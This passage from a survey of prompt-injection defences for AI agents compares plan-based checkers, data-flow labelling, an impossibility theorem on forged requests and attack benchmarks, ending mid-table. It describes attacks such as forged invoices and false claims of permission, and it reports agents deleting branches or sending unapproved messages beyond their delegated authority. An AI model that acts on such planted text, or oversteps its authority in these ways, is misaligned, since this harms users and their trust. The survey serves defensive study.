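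The critic checks whether an action serves the user's stated goal, which is a weaker test than auto mode's check that the user authorised the action. Deleting branches from a server serves the goal of cleaning up, so such a critic might well allow it. Chrome therefore also requires the user to confirm purchases, messages and other consequential actions, and has a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks, that the agent cannot visit without approval.

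### Comparing actions with a plan

A reviewer has to work out what the user wanted after the agent has already proposed something. Gong and Deng (2026), in *PlanGuard*, do this work in advance. Before the agent reads any outside content, a separate model receives only the user's instruction, I, and the descriptions of the available tools, T. It writes a set of expected actions:

S = P(I, T) = {a₁, a₂, …, aₖ}

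Here P is the planning model, and each action is a pair (t, v) that consists of a tool and its arguments. No email or web page can change the plan, because the planning model never reads one. When the agent later proposes an action, PlanGuard compares it with S:

- If the tool and arguments are identical to those of a planned action, the action runs.
- If the tool appears nowhere in the plan, PlanGuard blocks the action.
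- If the plan includes the tool but with different arguments, another model decides.

Arguments often differ for harmless reasons. The planning model might write "last_week" where the agent writes "lastweek". Exact matching alone blocked more than a quarter of harmless cases, so Gong and Deng added a model called the intent verifier to tell these differences from malicious ones. PlanGuard then runs or blocks the action without consulting the user.

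PlanGuard's verifier reads the instruction, the plan, the proposed action and the agent's reasoning for it. According to Gong and Deng, an attacker would struggle to put a persuasive message in the action's arguments, because a field for a date or an amount usually rejects other text. The reasoning lacks this protection because it is free text that the agent wrote after reading the attacker's message. Anthropic withholds such text from its classifier, whereas PlanGuard gives it to the verifier in the cases that fixed rules couldn't settle.

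PlanGuard treats the user's instruction as the "absolute root of trust" and assumes that outside content should not influence the agent's decisions. But software can fully check an action against the instruction only if the instruction is complete. "Send $240 to this account" is complete if the user supplies the account number, but "pay the plumber's latest invoice" leaves out details needed for the check. Gong and Deng acknowledge this problem with a similar request, "Pay the bill in the email". The planning model can predict a payment from such a request, but not the amount or the payee's account. If the invoice is forged, the agent will still use an expected tool, and the verifier will have no trusted account number to compare with the one on the invoice.

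The request to clean up branches is also incomplete. The planning model, which doesn't know the branches' names, might expect the agent to list them and delete some. The verifier would then have to judge the deletion. But the planning model could also guess that the user wants the server cleaned up. The plan would then contain the same mistake as the agent's, and PlanGuard could treat the deletion as expected. Keeping attackers away from the planning model doesn't clarify what the user meant.

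Programming agents often use one general tool to run any shell command, so the same tool can harmlessly list files or delete them in bulk. The rule against unplanned tools therefore blocks very little, and the system must rely mostly on the verifier.

### Planning where a value should come from

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SIEVE*, allow for values that nobody can know in advance. A model converts the user's request into an Intent Graph, which lists the expected tool calls and the order in which they may happen. For each argument, the graph also records one of three sources:

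- `Literal(c)` is a value from the user's request, such as an amount of $50.
- `Field(u, k)` is field k in the result of an earlier step u, such as the account number in a payee record.
- `Output(u)` is something in the result of step u that the graph can't pin down, often because the result is free text.

Ordinary code then checks each action. If the action matches exactly one step that is due and every argument has the expected value, the action runs without a further check by a model. An unexpected step or a wrong value counts as a deviation. If the action matches several steps, or an argument comes from free text, the code marks the action as unresolved. SIEVE sends deviations and unresolved actions to a second layer.

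If the plumber's invoice arrives as a structured record, SIEVE can require the agent to pay the figure in the amount field and ignore any other figure in the accompanying message. If the invoice is an ordinary email, the code can't determine which figure is correct, so the second layer checks the payment.

The second layer calculates a score from four signals:

score = 0.1 × similarity + 0.7 × necessity + 0.1 × source + 0.1 × (1 − risk)

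Similarity measures how closely the agent's justification resembles the request. Necessity is a model's estimate of whether the task requires the action, and source is a rating of how reliable the information is. Risk is a fixed value for each tool, such as 0.1 for reading a file, 0.9 for deleting one and 1 for transferring money. SIEVE runs the action if the score is at least 0.8, blocks it if the score is 0.5 or lower, and otherwise asks the user.

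Risk has very little influence under these weights. All else equal, a money transfer scores only 0.09 less than reading a file. The result depends mainly on the model's estimate of necessity. That model reads the earlier tool results and the agent's justification, so, like OpenAI's reviewer, it has more context than auto mode's classifier but is also more exposed to an attacker.

Suppose deleting the old branches reaches the second layer, with a risk of 0.9 and both similarity and source at 0.8. The score is then 0.17 + 0.7 × necessity. If necessity is between about 0.47 and 0.9, SIEVE asks the user before deleting the branches, but if it is 0.9 or higher, SIEVE deletes them without asking. A model might easily rate deletion that highly, since it is hard to clean up branches without deleting any. The action can be necessary on one reading of the request even if the user hasn't agreed to that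 reading.

SIEVE also assumes that the instruction comes from the user and is a sound basis for the graph. The graph helps less when the instruction tells the agent to do what someone else's text says. In an example from Liang and colleagues, the user tells the agent to follow the action item in a calendar event, but an attacker has replaced the event's description. SIEVE has no authentic version to compare the description with, and the user might not recognise the change either.

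### Checking each call without a plan

Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentVisor*, compare actions directly with the instructions and store no plan. Their auditing model reads the operator's standing instructions, the user's request and a cleaned history. The history lists earlier tool calls with a short summary of each result and leaves out the raw content. The model then makes three checks in order:

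1. Suitability asks whether this assistant may use the tool at all.
2. Taint asks whether the purpose of the action follows from the user's request or from a legitimate earlier step.
3. Integrity asks whether the arguments match the people, things and limits that the user named or earlier steps established.

If the plumber's customer asks only for a summary of an invoice, a payment should fail the taint check. If the customer asks for a payment to a named account and the agent tries to pay a different account, the payment should fail the integrity check.

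When an action fails the check, AgentVisor blocks it and sends the agent a correction that states which rule the action broke, what the agent must avoid and which goal it may still pursue. The agent then revises the action once. In the formal description, it writes the revision from the cleaned history, which should keep out the attacker's original text. AgentVisor runs the revised action without checking it again or asking the user. Ying and colleagues found that further rounds of correction added delay for little benefit.

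AgentVisor trusts the user's request less than PlanGuard or SIEVE does, because it also covers direct injection, in which the user is the attacker. It trusts the operator's instructions and accepts the user's request only if those instructions allow it. For instance, a refund assistant can act on a customer's request for a refund, but not on a request for access to company records.

This caution does not help much with the branches. A programming agent is allowed to delete branches, deletion fits the purpose of a clean-up, and the names match the agent's earlier listing, so the deletion could pass all three checks. If it failed one, the agent would get a second attempt, and that attempt would run even if the deletion was still too broad.

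### Rules about where data came from

Reviewers and plans both depend on how a model interprets the request. Information-flow control, a much older idea from computer security, avoids this dependence by labelling data and using the labels to decide whether to allow an action. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), by Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft, applies it to agents that read untrusted content.

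Each piece of data has an integrity label, trusted or untrusted. It also has a confidentiality label, which can be simply public or secret, or can list the people allowed to read the data. When an agent produces new data z from x and y, the software combines their labels:

ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y)

The symbol ⊔ combines two labels into the least restrictive label that is at least as strict as both. A summary of one trusted and one untrusted email is therefore untrusted. If Ann and Bob may read one document, and Bob and Carol may read another, only Bob may read a text based on both.

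The software applies two main policies to tool calls. The trusted-action policy allows a consequential action only if untrusted data influenced neither the decision to take it nor any argument that needs to be trusted. The permitted-flow policy allows data to be sent out only if every recipient is allowed to read it. An attacker's email may cause the model to request a payment, but it can't change the untrusted label that the request inherits from the email, so the software blocks the payment or asks a person to approve it.

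Strict labelling could make an agent almost useless, because once it reads one untrusted email, everything in its context counts as untrusted and every later consequential action needs approval. To avoid this, the software can store the email in a variable and show the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can pass the variable to a tool, or to a second model that reads the content in isolation. Willison proposed dividing the work between two models in this way in 2023, and the idea partly inspired Chrome's critic. FIDES, an earlier system that Kolluri and colleagues build on, also lets the planning model open the variable, but the model's context then becomes untrusted.

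Storing the account number from the plumber's invoice in a variable doesn't make it trustworthy. The agent could pass the number to the payment tool without reading it, so the decision to pay would remain trusted, but the number would still come from an untrusted email. If the policy requires a trusted account number, the software must ask the user to approve the payment. If the invoice is forged, the user has to recognise that the account number shown is wrong.

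Kolluri and colleagues' own agent, Prudentia, is designed to reduce the number of such requests. It has access to the labels and policies, and must explain why it needs to open a variable before opening it. It can also ask the user to endorse the variable's content, which makes that content trusted. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items that each need a consequential action, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. On the AgentDojo benchmark, Prudentia needed as few as about a third of the approvals required by an agent that asked before every consequential action. On a second benchmark, whose tasks never required it to open a variable, it needed none.

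An endorsement authorises much more than a single approval does. If the user overlooks a malicious instruction in the email, the agent can follow it with the same authority as the other ten items. Kolluri and colleagues assume that people notice and stop malicious actions, and leave the design of the prompts to future work. They offer no similar shortcut for secrecy, because whether someone should share private information usually depends on the situation.

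Chrome applies a related rule to websites. For each task, a gating function decides which sites are relevant. The design lets the agent read some of them and both read and act on others. Chrome can withhold the content of all other sites from the agent, and data the agent has read can go only to sites where it may act. The first version tracked only the sites where the agent could both read and act. A model that doesn't see untrusted web content still judges whether a new site is relevant, but the browser can enforce the limits once they are set.

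Data-flow rules would probably not have prevented the agent from deleting the old branches. The user's request was trusted, so if the list of branches was trusted too, the agent chose the deletion in a trusted context and the software would allow it. If outsiders could create branches, the software might label branch names untrusted and ask for approval. It would ask because outsiders could have written the names, not because the user might have meant only local copies.

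These rules treat the user as trustworthy and do not check whether the instruction is clear or complete. If the labels and policies are correct, the rules can block a stranger's command even when the user's request is vague. They do not protect against the agent misunderstanding a trusted request. Kolluri and colleagues expressly leave that problem out of scope, and conclude that information-flow control can replace human approval for security purposes, but not in general.

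## The theoretical limit on telling real requests from forged ones

Plans and data-flow rules can stop an agent from following instructions in a stranger's email, but they can't establish whether the bank account on a plumber's invoice belongs to the plumber. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that better checks will never completely remove this kind of doubt. In their view, a fully autonomous agent must either carry out some forged requests or refuse some genuine ones. The paper, released in May 2026 and revised in November, uses a theory of privacy to define an appropriate action and gives a short proof about what an agent can know when it decides.

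### Contextual integrity

Many defences try to make a model treat outside text as information and never as a command. A model that did this perfectly would ignore an emailed order to send a file. But an attacker could instead write that the user has already agreed to send the file. That is information, which the agent is supposed to use, and if it is false it can do as much harm as an order. Such a model would also be unable to handle routine appointment requests for a user, because that job requires acting on requests in other people's emails.

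Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian therefore ask whether an action is appropriate in its context. They take this test from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. She developed the theory in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) because existing theories of privacy gave unsatisfactory answers about surveillance in public places, where much of what a camera records is no secret. Under her theory, a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of its context. A patient can tell a doctor about an illness without losing any privacy, however sensitive the information is. A doctor who passed the same fact to the patient's employer would usually break the norms of health care.

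A norm of this kind has five parameters. Nissenbaum (2015), in *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, illustrates them with a bank that obtains a mortgage applicant's credit report. The credit bureau is the sender, the bank is the recipient, and the applicant is the subject, the person the information is about. The information type is whatever a credit report contains. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information may flow, in this case that the applicant signed a waiver. Other possible conditions are that the information is kept in confidence, is exchanged for payment or is required by law.

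Nissenbaum insists that none of the parameters can replace the others. A list of sensitive information types doesn't define privacy, because a doctor may be allowed to have information that an employer isn't. The subject's consent doesn't define it either, since consent is only one possible transmission principle.

The existing norms of a context can also be wrong or out of date. When a new technology breaks one, Nissenbaum compares the old and new flows of information by who gains and who loses, then by wider values such as fairness, and finally by the purposes of the context, such as curing disease. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, complain that research on language models tends to drop this part of the theory. They reviewed nine works and found that most had reduced contextual integrity to something narrower, such as sharing as little data as possible or complying with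 a privacy law. They point out that photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate the stranger's privacy.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge a similar gap in their proof, which takes the correct norm as given. In practice, an agent has to work out the norm as well as the facts, often from a casual remark by its user.

### One email and its five parameters

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the morning's emails. One of them appears to come from the plumber's office. It asks on which days next week the house will be empty, and mentions that the user has already authorised the assistant to reply. The agent could answer from the user's calendar. Each parameter of that reply has an apparent value, and each could be false:

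| Parameter | Apparent value | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The permission comes from the user | Only the writer of the email claims that the user gave it |
| Recipient | The plumber's office | The address belongs to somebody else |
| Subject | The user | The reply also reveals the movements of a housemate, who never agreed |
| Information type | Details for an appointment | The reply reveals when a burglar would find nobody at home |
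| Transmission principle | The user authorised the reply in advance | The user never did |

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend the theory from disclosures to actions in general, so "sender" here means the origin of a request or permission as well as of information. They apply the same parameters to an agent that pays a deposit to an undisclosed company, or that adds the user's spouse to an insurance contract without asking the spouse.

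If every value in the middle column is true, the reply is a convenience the user has arranged. An attacker only has to supply one false value that would make the action appropriate if true. An agent could refuse to believe any such claim, but it would then also reject the true ones.

Even an agent that gets all five parameters right can misjudge what the user would want. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the example of an email warning that the user may lose an important client unless someone confirms a meeting. Confirming serves the user's interests if the warning is true, but if the writer invented it, the appeal to those interests is the attack. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) also treats security as dependent on context, so the same action can be legitimate or a violation depending on who gave the command, what the task is and where information flows.

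### Two situations that look the same

The proof compares two possible states of the world. In the first, w⁺, the user did tell the plumber's office that the assistant would reply. In the second, w⁻, a burglar wrote the email. After the agent has run whatever checks it has, its observation in a state w is

O(w) = (z(w), u(w))

Here z is the evidence that the agent has verified, and u is everything else it has, including the text of the email. The observation covers the agent's memory, the earlier conversation and the results of all its tools. The theorem applies when three conditions hold:

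- The action is appropriate in w⁺ and inappropriate in w⁻.
- An attacker could bring about what the agent sees in w⁻ by changing only inputs under the attacker's control, without contradicting the verified evidence.
- The agent observes exactly the same thing in both states, so O(w⁺) = O(w⁻).

An agent's policy gives the probability that it acts on a particular observation. Since the observation is the same in both states, the probability must be the same too. If it is p, then

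P(act in w⁻) + P(refuse in w⁺) = p + (1 − p) = 1

An agent with p = 0.9 carries out 90% of such attacks and blocks 10% of such genuine requests. If its developer lowers p to 0.1, it carries out 10% of the attacks but blocks 90% of the genuine requests. At least one of the two error rates is always 50% or more. An agent that always makes the same decision on the same observation either carries out every such attack or blocks every such genuine request.

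Greater intelligence doesn't help here because, under the third condition, the two emails have no difference that a more capable model could notice and a weaker one overlook. The proof takes only a few lines because the conclusion follows almost directly from the conditions, so the result's practical importance depends on how often real deployments satisfy them.

The two percentages also describe only the cases that look alike, which may be a small part of an agent's work. Nor does the theorem determine the best p, which depends on how common forgeries are and what each mistake costs. Suppose that obeying a forged invoice loses $240, that refusing a genuine one causes $5 worth of delay, and that a share q of identical-looking invoices are forged. Paying loses less on average if

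240q < 5(1 − q)

This holds when q is below 1/49, or about 2%. Paying is then a sensible bet, although the agent will pay every forgery of that kind. The share of forgeries may not stay that low, however, because attackers have a reason to send more of whatever works.

Two other impossibility results from 2026 have different causes and therefore different remedies. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant and Lohani, 2026) examines whether a model can identify where a piece of text came from when it processes trusted and untrusted text through the same internal representations. The lowest possible error rate depends on the total variation distance d between the two sets of representations, which is 0 when their distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. If both kinds of text are equally common, that error rate is (1 − d)/2.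 An architecture that kept trusted and untrusted text separate could avoid this limit but not Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's, because proof that a claim arrived in an outsider's email doesn't show whether the claim is true.

*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) concerns wrappers, programs that rewrite a prompt before the model reads it. It proves that no wrapper can simultaneously treat similar prompts similarly, leave safe prompts unchanged, and make every output safe. The proof doesn't cover systems that may reject a prompt outright, but Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's result does, since wrongly rejecting a request is one of the two kinds of error they analyze.

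### What further checks can change

The theorem is conditional, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state that it does not prove that identical-looking pairs exist in every deployment. In their abstract, however, they suggest that an attacker can always construct a context in which a forbidden action looks legitimate. They also prove that the trade-off persists under every set of checks, provided that each set leaves at least one action with an identical-looking pair. They support this assumption only informally. They argue that attackers can invent an unlimited range of contexts, whereas each check covers only some of them.

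That is plausible for an assistant that reads anyone's email and can take hundreds of different actions, but much less so for an agent with a narrow job. Suppose a company's agent may pay only the accounts in a supplier register that outsiders can't edit. An invoice with a substituted account number contradicts verified evidence, so the second condition fails and the theorem no longer applies to that forgery. The attacker would have to corrupt the register or use a different lie, such as a bill in the real supplier's name for work that nobody did.

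Signatures can deal with false claims of permission. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a signed mandate that limits in advance what the agent may do, as AP2's open mandates do, and also lists the actions that need fresh approval. When a person has approved a specific action, the agent's signed record of it must also carry that person's signature. Software that enforced this scheme would ignore any claim in an email about what the user had authorised.

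But the scheme does not show which of those sentences are true. If the user told the plumber's office by phone that the assistant would reply, what the email says is true but no signature exists, so the agent refuses a genuine request. In the proof's terms, the developer has set p to 0 for every unsigned claim. Users can recover some of the lost convenience by signing more mandates, but this takes effort and they must foresee what they will want.

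Verifying who sent a message also helps, but a verified sender can still lie, and an attacker who takes over the plumber's email account will pass the check. The verification can also fail. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) analyses systems that make a stolen credential useless outside the program it was issued to, and finds that this protection is only as strong as the method of identifying the program.

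Software can check a claim about an organisation's rules by looking them up. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a protocol that checks an agent against the same record of authority that governs the organisation's human staff. The protocol also checks that the evidence is up to date and counts the amount against spending limits before it issues a single-use permission. A false claim that company policy allows a payment would fail the check against the record. However, someone has to keep the record accurate, and few households keep a record of what they have told, for example, a plumber.

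The agent can also ask the user. This resolves the doubt if the user knows the answer, such as whether they gave a particular permission last week. But the user may be no better able than the agent to recognise an account number, and how reliably people settle doubtful cases has to be tested experimentally. Each question also reduces the autonomy that people use agents for. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept all these remedies, and claim only that an agent that must decide alone faces the trade-off.

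### Agents that can do less

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue for restricting what agents do. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. They propose instead to build agents for particular jobs and ensure that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text cannot trigger any consequential action. Such an agent can't perform arbitrary tasks, but they consider this a worthwhile trade-off.

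Their rule is consistent with the theorem. It sets p to 0 wherever an action would depend on an outsider's word, so the agent also refuses genuine requests of that kind. Careful design can increase the useful work the agent can still do by making fewer actions depend on untrusted text.

In the most restrictive pattern, the model only translates a request into one of a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. A customer-service agent built this way might retrieve a link to the customer's last order or point them to the password settings. A more permissive pattern fixes the plan in advance, as PlanGuard does. If a user asks an agent to send today's schedule to their boss, text hidden in a calendar entry can't add a recipient or a second email, but it can still change the email's content.

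A third pattern isolates each document. Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. A separate model without tools reads each file and may answer only yes or no when asked whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can then no longer make the agent send out other documents. At worst it can pass for an invoice, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that an attacker could achieve the same by submitting an actual invoice. Isolating documents keeps the attacker from controlling the agent, but it cannot expose a forged invoice.

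Estimates of how much protection reduces task completion vary with the method of counting. Kolluri and colleagues report that earlier systems with guarantees lost up to 30% of task completion on AgentDojo, but they consider the comparison unfair because the protected agents were judged without human help, while the unprotected agents in effect had unlimited approvals. They therefore counted the tasks that agents completed without any approvals. Using OpenAI's o3-mini model, an agent that must ask before every consequential action completed 24.3% of tasks this way. Their agent Prudentia, which asks only when its data-flow rules can't clear an action, completed 59.1%.

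On the second benchmark, which involved posting comments and voting on websites, Prudentia blocked every attack and completed at least as many tasks as an unprotected agent with all four models. There was no trade-off between security and task completion because these tasks never required the agent to act on what a stranger had written. Hiding the strangers' text even helped, since it could no longer confuse the agent.

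*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect prompt injection, reports much less favourable results for two controls on what agents may do, Progent and a simplified version of CaMeL. In tests with five models, neither clearly reduced successful attacks, and Progent cut the agents' usefulness by 64–75% on three of the four models for which the benchmark recorded it. These results apply only to the benchmark's own adaptations of the two systems, but they suggest that developers who add a secure design to an agent built differently may lose the security guarantee and still make the agent less useful.

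The 2026 position paper *Architecting Secure AI Agents* rejects fixed plans for complex work, arguing that a general-purpose agent has to change its plans and security policies as it learns more. It concedes that untrusted data can then influence both. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also want to keep agents flexible. They propose training models on pairs of similar-looking requests that differ in what the user has delegated, and using software to check claims against reliable records. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues would expect models trained this way to remain fallible. The restrictions that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues favor seem the better choice for a payment agent in a company with good records, but they would rule out much of what people want from a personal assistant.

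### How current agents compare with the limit

In most of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiments, the agent had the information it needed to avoid the errors they measured, so these are not the unavoidable errors that the theorem describes.

One set of tests used generated pairs of realistic work emails. The harmful email in each pair contained a clause falsely implying that the assistant already had permission to reply, while the harmless one contained an ordinary invitation to reply. The two were otherwise almost identical in length, tone and subject, and both mentioned an assistant or an automated reply. With the harmful email, the user had asked only for something like a summary, but with the harmless one, the user had told the agent to deal with such messages.

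Classifiers that detect prompt injection performed close to chance on these emails, with AUROC scores between 0.43 and 0.59. AUROC is the probability that a classifier rates a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless email, so a perfect classifier scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. The theorem doesn't explain this failure, since the emails differ by a clause that a better classifier might learn to spot. But that classifier would flag true claims of permission along with false ones, and the theorem does apply to telling those apart.

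The agents themselves could see the user's instruction, and some used it well. When an email falsely implied permission, Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent an unauthorised reply in 0.67% of cases, compared with 8.0% for GPT-5.4, 32.7% for GPT-5.2 and 49.7% for Gemini 3 Pro. Against adaptive attacks, however, Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent an unauthorised email in 96.7% of 150 scenarios.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tested SecAlign, which trains a model to separate instructions from data. They conclude that current safety training may make agents worse both at resisting this kind of manipulation and at doing what users have authorised. *INFUSE*, however, found that models with this type of training were the only defence it added that measurably reduced successful attacks. Both findings may hold, since training against embedded commands need not help against a false statement of fact.

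The damage to usefulness also varies between defences. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) tested 48 configurations of models and defences on texts, such as product reviews, that contain a sentence resembling an instruction. It recorded separately whether the model obeyed the sentence, processed it as part of the text or ignored it. Among defences that allowed similar numbers of hijackings, models differed in how faithfully they handled the text. Some of the loss of usefulness that developers accept for security is therefore due to the particular defence.

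Agents can also exceed their authority when nobody is trying to fool them. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 300 scenarios in which a user lets an agent act on a certain kind of request from a colleague, and the colleague later asks for something outside that permission. For example, a finance director tells the agent to pull standard reports whenever a colleague asks for them, and the colleague eventually asks it to approve an expense. The agent should check with the director before approving it.

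In one version of each scenario, the out-of-scope request came straight after the user gave permission. In another, the agent first handled between one and ten legitimate requests. This history made all three models more careful:

| Model | Out-of-scope actions without history | Out-of-scope actions with history |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.9% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2% | 24.2% |
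| GPT-5.4 | 36.2% | 24.5% |

After a history of earlier exchanges, the models still carried out 93–94% of permitted requests, so they had not simply become reluctant to act. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had designed the scenarios to study the opposite danger, that a run of routine approvals would make agents overconfident. A history apparently gives the agent examples of what the user meant, but an attacker who can shape the early exchanges may be able to widen what the agent later treats as normal.

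Some of these errors are open to dispute. In one scenario, the user lets the agent "make or update tasks" for a colleague, who later asks the agent to mark a task as high priority. The experiment counts this as out of scope, but many people would say that changing a task's priority counts as updating it. About a quarter of the scenarios involve a similarly small step beyond the permission, so the true rates of overreach may be lower than those in the table. The comparison between the two columns is more reliable because both use the same scenarios and the same definition of an error.

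An agent can also treat permission for one request as permission for another in the same message. In 100 further scenarios, a colleague's email asked the agent to do an internal job that the user had delegated, such as updating the status of a legal case. The email also asked it to send an outsider a message that the user had not approved, such as telling another firm's lawyer that a contract clause was acceptable. The agents nearly always did the internal job, but GPT-5.2 also sent the unapproved message 65% of the time, compared with 34% for GPT-5.4 and 6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

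Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian then added a statement from the user that any external communication needed their approval. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stopped sending the outside messages, and GPT-5.2's rate fell to 12%. Because one sentence from the user removed most of the error, it may not be a basic weakness of the models. However, the user has to think of that sentence in advance, and a restriction that is too broad will make the agent refuse useful work. Tests that count only security violations do not measure that loss.

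## Tests of automated checks under attack

A good test of a check measures both the attacks it lets through and the useful work it prevents. The tester gives an agent a user's task, such as summarising the week's invoices, and plants text where the agent will read it, perhaps in an email. The planted text is meant to make the agent do something harmful, such as pay a stranger. After each run, the tester records whether the agent took the harmful action and whether it finished the user's task. Results from many runs give an attack success rate and a task completion rate. Testers usually also run the tasks with nothing planted, to see how much ordinary work the check prevents.

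AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, is the model for many later tests. Its agents work in four simulated settings: a bank account, the Slack messaging service, a travel service and an office with email, calendar and files. The benchmark includes code that checks whether each task is complete. According to Liang and colleagues, AgentDojo's users typically state the operation they want, which gives a check something definite to compare the agent's actions with. In AgentLure, a benchmark from 2026, the agent has to work out the right action from what it reads, as it would if a user asked it to "pay the bill in the email".

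AgentDojo also tests the same harmful goals in several wordings, and the wording can greatly affect how often an attack succeeds. Liang and colleagues ran four of them against an undefended agent built on DeepSeek-V3.1. Three succeeded in only 1.7–2.6% of attempts, while the fourth, which was disguised as an urgent message from the user, succeeded in 41.3%. The average of 12.0% understates the risk because an attacker would use the fourth.

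Testers also differ in what they count as a successful attack. On WASP, a benchmark of browser agents, Kolluri and colleagues counted any attack that diverted the agent from its task, even if the attacker never reached their goal. Gong and Deng counted only attacks that produced the harmful action. Some testers report the share of attempts that succeed, while others report the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds, which is higher whenever the attacker can try again.

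### Attacks tuned to another system

An attack refined against one model exploits that model's particular weaknesses. The same attack may fail against another model, even if that model is vulnerable to attacks written specifically for it. A low success rate for attacks developed on other models is therefore weak evidence of how a model would do against someone who could study it first.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) shows how much test results depend on the attacker. OpenAI trained the model GPT-Red to find prompt injections by rewarding it for successful attacks while other models learned to resist them. OpenAI then set it against GPT-5.1 in a copy of an earlier contest for human attackers, using scenarios that GPT-Red had not trained on. Against the same target model, the human attackers had succeeded in 13% of the scenarios, and GPT-Red succeeded in 84%. A report based only on the human attempts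 would have greatly understated the target model's weakness.

GPT-Red also attacked a live agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation, then used the resulting attacks on the real agent and achieved all three of its goals, which included cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancelling another customer's order. An attacker doesn't need to practise on the target if a close enough copy is available.

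Checks face the same problem. Kolluri and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues in which attacks got past a combination of two training-based defences every time, and past 12 other defences about as easily. Liang and colleagues tested their own system, SIEVE, against an attacker model that was given SIEVE's scoring rule and its record of the original attack. The model rewrote each of 320 attacks once, and the success rate rose from 5.94% to 7.5%, or five more successful attacks. The rise is modest, but the model could not use the results to revise its attacks further.

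Repeated attempts can make an attack much more likely to succeed. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, covering an agent that operated a graphical interface. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt attackers had got through in 78.6% of cases. With safeguards, they had got through in 57.1% of cases by the 200th attempt. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed, even without safeguards.

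If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, 25 attempts would almost guarantee one. The success rate was only 78.6% after 200 attempts, which suggests that some scenarios were nearly immune while attacks succeeded quickly in others. An average doesn't show this difference, so an attack success rate describes a model in a particular setting, against a particular attacker with a given number of attempts.

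### Models without a separate check

Developers train their models to ignore injected instructions, so an agent has some resistance before any check runs. OpenAI measured this resistance in its GPT-5.6 models using GPT-Red. In a section added in August, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) defines the attack success rate as successful attacks divided by all queries to the model under attack. In both the direct and indirect tests, the attacker controls a single message.

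TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that direct attacks, which a user types, succeeded about 0.05% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three models. Indirect attacks, which arrive through tools, succeeded against Sol 3.77% of the time, about 75 times as often. They succeeded 3.32% of the time against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, the smallest. Sol was slightly more vulnerable to indirect attacks than the two smaller models, so greater capability alone did not make a model more resistant to them.

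By September, OpenAI had raised resistance to indirect attacks from 96.23% to 99.79%, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), so 0.21% of these attacks still succeeded. Resistance to direct attacks reached 99.99%. OpenAI also retired two older tests because recent models had come close to perfect scores on them.

These gains are large, but OpenAI had used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 and continued the approach with Astra, so the models were tested against a kind of attacker they had trained against. Some of the improvement may not carry over to attackers that use different methods. OpenAI did check that the models had not become more resistant by refusing more ordinary requests or losing general ability.

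A model's reported score can change even when the test stays the same. VentureBeat reported that GPT-5.5 scored 0.963 in April 2026 on known attacks through connected apps, where 1 is perfect. OpenAI's July system card lists the same model at 1.000. OpenAI says its comparison figures come from recent versions of older models, which may differ from the versions it tested at launch.

Anthropic's tests use an attacker that adapts to the model. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8, 31.5% of attempts against a browser agent succeeded without safeguards, compared with 50.7% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6. With safeguards on, the rate for Opus 4.8 fell to 0.5%, and to zero across 129 environments when Anthropic also turned off the model's extended reasoning.

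Google's older figures, reported by SecurityWeek, come from an attack on an email assistant that tries many wordings, drops those that fail and develops the promising ones. It succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5. Both models date from 2025 or before, so the figures are better evidence of a trend than of how vulnerable Gemini is now.

These percentages can't be used to rank the three companies. GPT-Red succeeded on 3.77% of queries and Anthropic's attacker on 31.5% of attempts, but the two attackers were used in different scenarios. Comparing the two companies' agents would require testing both against the same attacks.

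### Claude Code and Codex under the same attacks

Anthropic commissioned such a comparison from Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, and published the results in August 2026. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 indirect-injection scenarios, kept them secret from Anthropic, and ran each one ten times against each model. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as the theft of private data or a fraudulent payment.

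The test covered Claude Code version 2.1.205 and Codex version 0.144.5, the latest public releases on 17 July. Each product ran with its automated check and again with no check. The percentages correspond to these counts:

| Model and mode | Protection around the model | Successful attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Full Access | None | 137 of 720 | 19.03% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Auto-review | Sandbox and reviewer | 42 of 720 | 5.83% |
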